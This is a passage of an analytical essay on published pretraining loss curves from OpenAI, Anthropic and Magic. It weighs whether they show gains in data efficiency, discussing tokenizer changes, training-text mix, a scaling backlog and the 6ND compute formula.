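The chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release but wanted the same losses plotted against training compute. Without each model's size and number of training tokens, the chart can't show whether OpenAI's models have become more data-efficient.

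The slow years are as hard to interpret as the fast one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. But if the later models were smaller or trained on less text, they reached the same loss with fewer resources, so efficiency improved even though loss hardly changed.

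The change in 2026 has several possible explanations, and they have different implications for data efficiency.

One possible explanation is a backlog. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then put two years of accumulated research and unused computing power into a few models in quick succession. If so, much of the drop in loss came from larger models and more training, which doesn't show how much an architecture learns from a given text. The accumulated research could include real gains in data efficiency, but they would have built up over two years, not a few months.

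Better methods are another possible explanation, since any large improvement in architecture, optimizer or training text would lower the loss at the same compute. This explanation is the most favourable to data efficiency, but as with every compute gain so far, some or all of the gain could come from better use of parameters.

The mix of training text could also have changed. Raschka expects some future gains to come from routine work such as deciding how much code to include. Training on more code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code even if the model learned no more from each token, and it might raise the loss on other text.

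Finally, part of the change could be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token usually covers more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, loss per token would have risen at the switch, hiding some of the progress before 2026. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

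### Anthropic's curve and Magic's claim

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss in reply to OpenAI's. Both charts show loss falling over time, but neither plots it against tokens or compute, so Anthropic's has the same limitation as OpenAI's. The curves also can't show which company's models are more data-efficient, because the models differ in tokenizer and training text.

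Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) does plot loss against compute. Magic, which develops coding models, reports that its training recipe is more than 10 times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight models. On private code that Magic's models had not been trained on, one of them matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.202 bits per byte with about 1/48 of the compute. A further run with ten times the compute reached 0.194.

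Magic credits its gains to dozens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and training text. Its results suggest that the choice of text matters a lot. Compared with the same DeepSeek model, Magic's compute gain is 21-fold on mathematics papers and 120-fold on computer science papers. An architecture that learned more from every token would probably help with both about equally. The roughly sixfold difference is easier to explain if Magic trained on more computer science text, which would fit its aim of building models that write code and do AI research.

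Magic calculates compute with the usual formula, 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, and its chart does not separate the two. If it trained with the same number of tokens per parameter as DeepSeek, a 48-fold gain in compute efficiency would mean about 7 times fewer tokens. If the whole gain came from using fewer parameters, the number of tokens would not change.
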